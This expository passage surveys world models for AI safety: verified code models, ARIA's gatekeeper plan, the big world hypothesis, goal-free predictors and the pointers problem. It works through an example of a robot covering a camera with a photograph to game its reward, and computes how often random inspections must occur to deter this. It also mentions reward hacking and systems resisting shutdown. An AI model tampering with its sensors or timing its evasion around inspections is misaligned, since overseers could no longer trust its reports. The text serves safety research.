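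A model built separately from the agent avoids some of these problems. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a person declares the rules of a world in symbols, and an AI model writes a program that must reproduce them exactly. An agent that plans with this program makes no errors about the declared rules. The remaining errors come from the declaration and from perception. For example, the program may have a boiler's correct rated output, but limescale has reduced what the boiler actually produces. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learning models in a form that still allows formal analysis, so that a system could detect and correct differences between the model and the world while it operates.

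An accurate model is not enough for safety either. The review *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) describes how errors in observation, memory, evaluation and execution can lead to unsafe decisions. For example, a heating controller with a perfect model of the house will still overheat it if a draught cools the thermometer.

The practical side of this programme has changed since 2024. ARIA, a British research funding agency, set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. In November 2025 it stopped a planned phase of machine-learning research because it expected many of the required capabilities to arrive soon anyway (ARIA, 2025). Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that £18 million has moved to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The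 plan starts with cybersecurity, and Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. Software is a sensible place to start, since people can specify a program's behaviour far more completely than a household's.

### A world larger than the agent

If an agent can't generalise beyond what it has learned about its environment, the difficulty of learning about the environment limits its capability. Richens and colleagues argue that training an agent to handle a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder. Where nobody can learn the dynamics in advance, the agent has to learn them while it acts, and it can learn only as fast as the relevant conditions occur. For example, a controller can't learn from experience how a house behaves in a hard frost until there is one.

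Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed's *big world hypothesis* is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment, which would make this limit severe. Even 300 yes-or-no facts have about 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no agent could store a separate entry for each.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives the limit from the fact that an agent is part of its world. One of its examples is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can run any computer program, so a patch of cells could be an agent. However large the patch, the rest of the grid is larger, and the agent's inputs come from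 the cells at its border. *Embedded Agency* adds that an agent's complete model of its environment would have to include the agent itself, along with that model.

Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal in their setting. The result depends on the goal they give the agent, which is to keep making its behaviour more complex while keeping it predictable from its past experience. A thermostat doesn't have this goal, and never learning doesn't make it perform worse.

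The main reply to the big-world argument is that most goals concern only a small part of the world. Khetarpal and colleagues use *affordances*, the actions that will have their intended result in a given state. For example, picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's hand is beside the block, but not when it is across the room. In simulated tabletop tasks, the robot earned higher rewards when a language model predicted only the results of such actions than when the model was used to predict everything. The narrower predictions helped because the model was unreliable, and the robot no longer spent time searching through actions that would achieve nothing.

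Someone still has to know which part of the world matters. In another test, Khetarpal and colleagues gave the robot a perfect simulator but varied the accuracy of its list of affordances. When the list was inaccurate and the robot had little time to search, it failed badly at stacking three blocks. Lu and colleagues make a related point about *bottlenecks*, the few steps on which a whole plan depends. An agent may work well enough for a long time with a wrong model of a step it rarely takes, and nobody will notice the error until a plan relies on that step.

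*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with a more optimistic view, the *platonic representation hypothesis* of Huh and colleagues. According to this hypothesis, large networks converge on a shared model of reality, partly because they favour simple explanations of their data. If so, a fairly small network might capture the rules of a very large world, but an agent needs more than the rules. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that someone with perfect knowledge of physics would still need further facts about human cells to know whether a molecule is toxic to people.

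They also answer the objection that the world is too complex for a safety check. A model can include uncertainty, and it can allow for several kinds of human behaviour without predicting which will occur. For instance, a verifier could require a heating plan to be safe whether or not somebody opens a window. But if the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees only about a 37% chance of safety. To guarantee 99%, the chance of error per step would have to be about a hundred times smaller.

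Dalrymple and colleagues add that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because a dangerous system might need an accurate model of only one route to its goal, whereas the verifier's model has to cover every route that could do harm.

### Short horizons and predictors without goals

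The results on myopic agents and single rewards showed that an agent can manage with much less modelling if it pursues only immediate results or only one reward. This suggests that giving AI systems short horizons and narrow goals could make them safer, because they would never need enough information to cause serious trouble.

The theorems set a minimum, but no maximum, on the information a system has, so they don't support the suggestion's assumption that it has only what its task requires. A large network with a narrow job may retain a great deal from its earlier training, which it could use if given a new instruction.

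A system needs a good model to deceive its supervisors or to prevent them from switching it off, so limited knowledge protects against such plans. But a system also needs knowledge to avoid accidents. A controller that knows nothing about carbon monoxide will shut a flue to save heat, without any plan to harm anyone. An agent with a short horizon can also still have long-run effects. For example, a controller that chooses the cheapest way to heat the house each hour may use up all the oil before January. Richens and colleagues associate *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns reward in ways its designers did not intend, with long horizons in particular. Shorter horizons therefore probably reduce some serious risks but leave ordinary accidents about as likely.

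Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different kind of restriction in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would have a detailed world model but no goals of its own. It would form theories to explain its data, and answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty about those theories. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an earlier version of the approach, in which a neural network learns to estimate the probabilities of many theories given the data, so that it doesn't rely on one that may fail in a new situation.

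The difficulty is that a good world model is most of what a planner needs. Harwood and colleagues point out that, if computing time is no obstacle, an agent with a perfect model can act optimally by predicting the result of each possible action and choosing the best. A short program could do this by querying a predictor that has no goals. With five possible actions at each of ten steps, the program would have to check about ten million sequences. If a good list of affordances narrowed the options to two actions per step, it would have to check only 1,024.

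The separation is still useful. Somebody has to write that program, choose its goal and connect it to the world, and a developer can limit who does this. The predictor could also check the plans of other agents. The proposal therefore protects better against a system that develops harmful aims of its own than against a person who wants to misuse it.

A predictor that never acts also has trouble learning causes, like the visitor who could not tell a heat lamp from an indicator light. People or other machines would have to run experiments for it. Its forecasts may also change what happens, for example if people switch off a boiler after a forecast that it will fail. Training a system to make accurate forecasts could then reward it for self-fulfilling ones, unless its designers guard against this.

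### Goals about things the sensors don't show

People usually care about facts beyond a sensor's reading. Suppose a robot has to keep a statue in a gallery overnight while a camera points at it. Thieves come on 10% of nights, and if the robot stands guard, it stops them 80% of the time. The robot could instead put a photograph of the statue in front of the lens.

| Robot's action | Camera shows a statue in the morning | Statue is there in the morning |
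|---|---|---|
| Stands guard | 98% | 98% |
| Puts up the photograph | 100% | 90% |

A robot that maximises its chance of a good picture will put up the photograph, while one whose goal is to keep the statue will guard it. More generally, a system trained on human feedback might take control of whatever produces its reward instead of doing what people want. Dalrymple and colleagues list this problem among the main risks of advanced AI.

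The two goals also require different information. After an unguarded night, whether the statue is still there is uncertain by about 0.47 bits. The camera removes all of that uncertainty if its lens is clear and none if it is covered. A robot whose goal is to raise the alarm when the statue is missing therefore has a reason to protect the camera, while a robot whose goal is only to get the picture has no use for the information.

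In a 2020 post, John Wentworth described the *pointers problem*, which makes the better goal hard to state. People's goals are about variables in their own models of the world, such as whether the statue is there, and they can't observe most of those variables directly. To give an AI system such a goal, a designer has to identify the corresponding variable in the system's model, and there may not be one. The robot might instead track what the camera would show if nothing covered it. This would match whether the statue is there on nearly every night, but not if a thief leaves a good replica.

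Extraction alone does not solve this problem, because the observer must already be able to name the states the questions refer to. Cifuentes allows for states that the agent can't see, but only by assuming that the agent does well at goals that mention them. Training can't be relied on to teach the agent the distinction either. Nayebi's results imply that an agent need not distinguish situations that no goal tests, and a reward based only on the camera never tests whether the statue is real.

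Inspections can add such a test. Suppose an inspector visits on random mornings and bases the reward on the statue instead of the picture. Standing guard still earns 0.98 on average, while the photograph earns 1 without an inspection and 0.9 with one. Standing guard is therefore better only if the inspector comes on more than 20% of mornings. If the inspector also refuses any reward when the lens is covered, anything above 2% is enough. Both figures assume that the robot can't tell in advance when the inspector will come.

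The theorems do not show that an agent *will* pursue the reading. The robot has to know how cameras work to use the photograph, and a simpler robot might find that keeping the statue in place is the only way to get a good picture. This is somewhat reassuring for simple systems, but it also means a method that works on a weak agent may fail on a stronger one.

Dalrymple and colleagues' approach would put the statue itself in the safety specification. A verifier would reject the photograph if its world model included the statue and the possibility of covering the lens. Ammann also proposes checking whether a system's observations match a mathematical model of the environment while the system runs. A photograph might fail that check because it wouldn't darken at dusk, but a recording of the previous evening might pass.
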